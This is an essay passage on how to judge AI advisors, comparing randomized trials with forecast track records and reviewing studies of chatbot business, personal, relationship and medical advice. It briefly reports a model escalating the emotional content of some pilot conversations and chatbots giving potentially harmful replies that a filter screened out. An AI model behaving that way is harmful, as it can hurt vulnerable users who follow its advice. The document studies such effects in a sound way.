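The lender that split its applications between the AI advisor and its old model could compare profit per applicant instead of early missed payments. A refused applicant adds zero to the total in both groups, so the lender doesn't need to know whether that person would have repaid. If the advisor's high PDs push borrowers into default, the losses reduce its group's profit. But loan profits vary so much that the trial has to be large. With the 70% approval rate and the profits and losses above, average profit is about $78 per applicant. Detecting a $20 improvement with 80% probability would take about 32,000 applicants in each group.

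The closest thing to such a trial for general business advice took place in Kenya. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small business owners, from poultry farmers to fast-food sellers. Half got a WhatsApp business assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The others got ordinary business guides, which almost nobody used. The researchers surveyed everyone about revenue and profit four times over two months, and 97% answered every time.

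On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. The estimated effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so a modest benefit or a small harm is still possible. But in a comparison the researchers had planned in advance, owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while those whose businesses were doing badly lost about 8%. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and describes the gain more cautiously.

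Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The weaker businesses more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more. The stronger ones found specific changes, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. This explanation comes from an exploratory reading of the messages and survey answers, so it is less certain than the difference in results between the groups. The owners also reported their own profits, and two months is a short time for a business. Even so, similar answers seem to have helped some owners and hurt others, which is a serious warning against judging an advisor by its answers alone.

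In a larger trial by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of the first group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the control group. More than 60% said they had followed it even when the stakes were high.

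Just after the conversation, the people who got advice had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

The study does show why the control group matters. People who followed the personal advice reported larger gains in well-being than people who ignored it, and a vendor with data only on its own customers would surely advertise that difference. But people in the control group who followed suggestions about their hobbies had gains at least as large. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

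Trials from 2026 are longer or closer to specialist advice, but they still provide little evidence about how people's lives turn out. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Some versions of the model had information about the user from a survey or from earlier conversations. How competent, useful and close the AI seemed to people depended more on repeated use than on this personal information. The trial measured attitudes and behaviour in the study, not whether anyone's relationships improved, and again it had no group without AI.

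In a trial described by the Oxford Internet Institute, nearly 1,300 people worked through medical scenarios, naming the likely condition and deciding what to do. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. The participants were not ill, and sick people might try harder, but that is unlikely to explain a 60-point gap. A record of the chatbots' own answers would not have shown this gap.

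### Average effects and individual cases

A trial measures the average effect of having an advisor, while a track record shows how accurate the advisor's forecasts were in each case. A café owner can't learn from the Kenyan trial whether last week's suggestion to cut prices was sound, or from a perfect record of sales forecasts whether the assistant would raise her profits.

Trials are also slow compared with the pace at which AI models improve. Recruitment for the Kenyan trial began in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out, and customers now use much stronger models. It is not known whether the split between strong and weak businesses would persist with a 2026 model. Repeating a trial for every new version would be expensive, but sometimes affordable. Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour and a $4 bonus, or about $47,000 for the five days, excluding the initial survey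 and the researchers' time.

The ethical limits are harder to get around. Researchers can easily justify withholding an AI advisor from half the participants while nobody knows whether it helps, but giving people advice that might harm them is harder to justify. In a pilot, Akbulut and colleagues saw their model escalate the emotional content of some conversations, so they changed its instructions before the main trial. Luettgau and colleagues screened every message and replaced any that their software flagged as harmful. They estimate that without the filter, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Those precautions were right, but they mean the trial tested a safer product than the one people use at home. It also left out intensive use and people in crisis, for whom bad advice is most dangerous.

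A trial that also collects a record is more useful than a trial or a record alone. If the Kenyan assistant had given each owner a dated forecast of how a price cut would affect profits, the researchers could have checked whether it was too optimistic about the weaker businesses. They would still have needed the control group to estimate what those businesses would have earned without the assistant.
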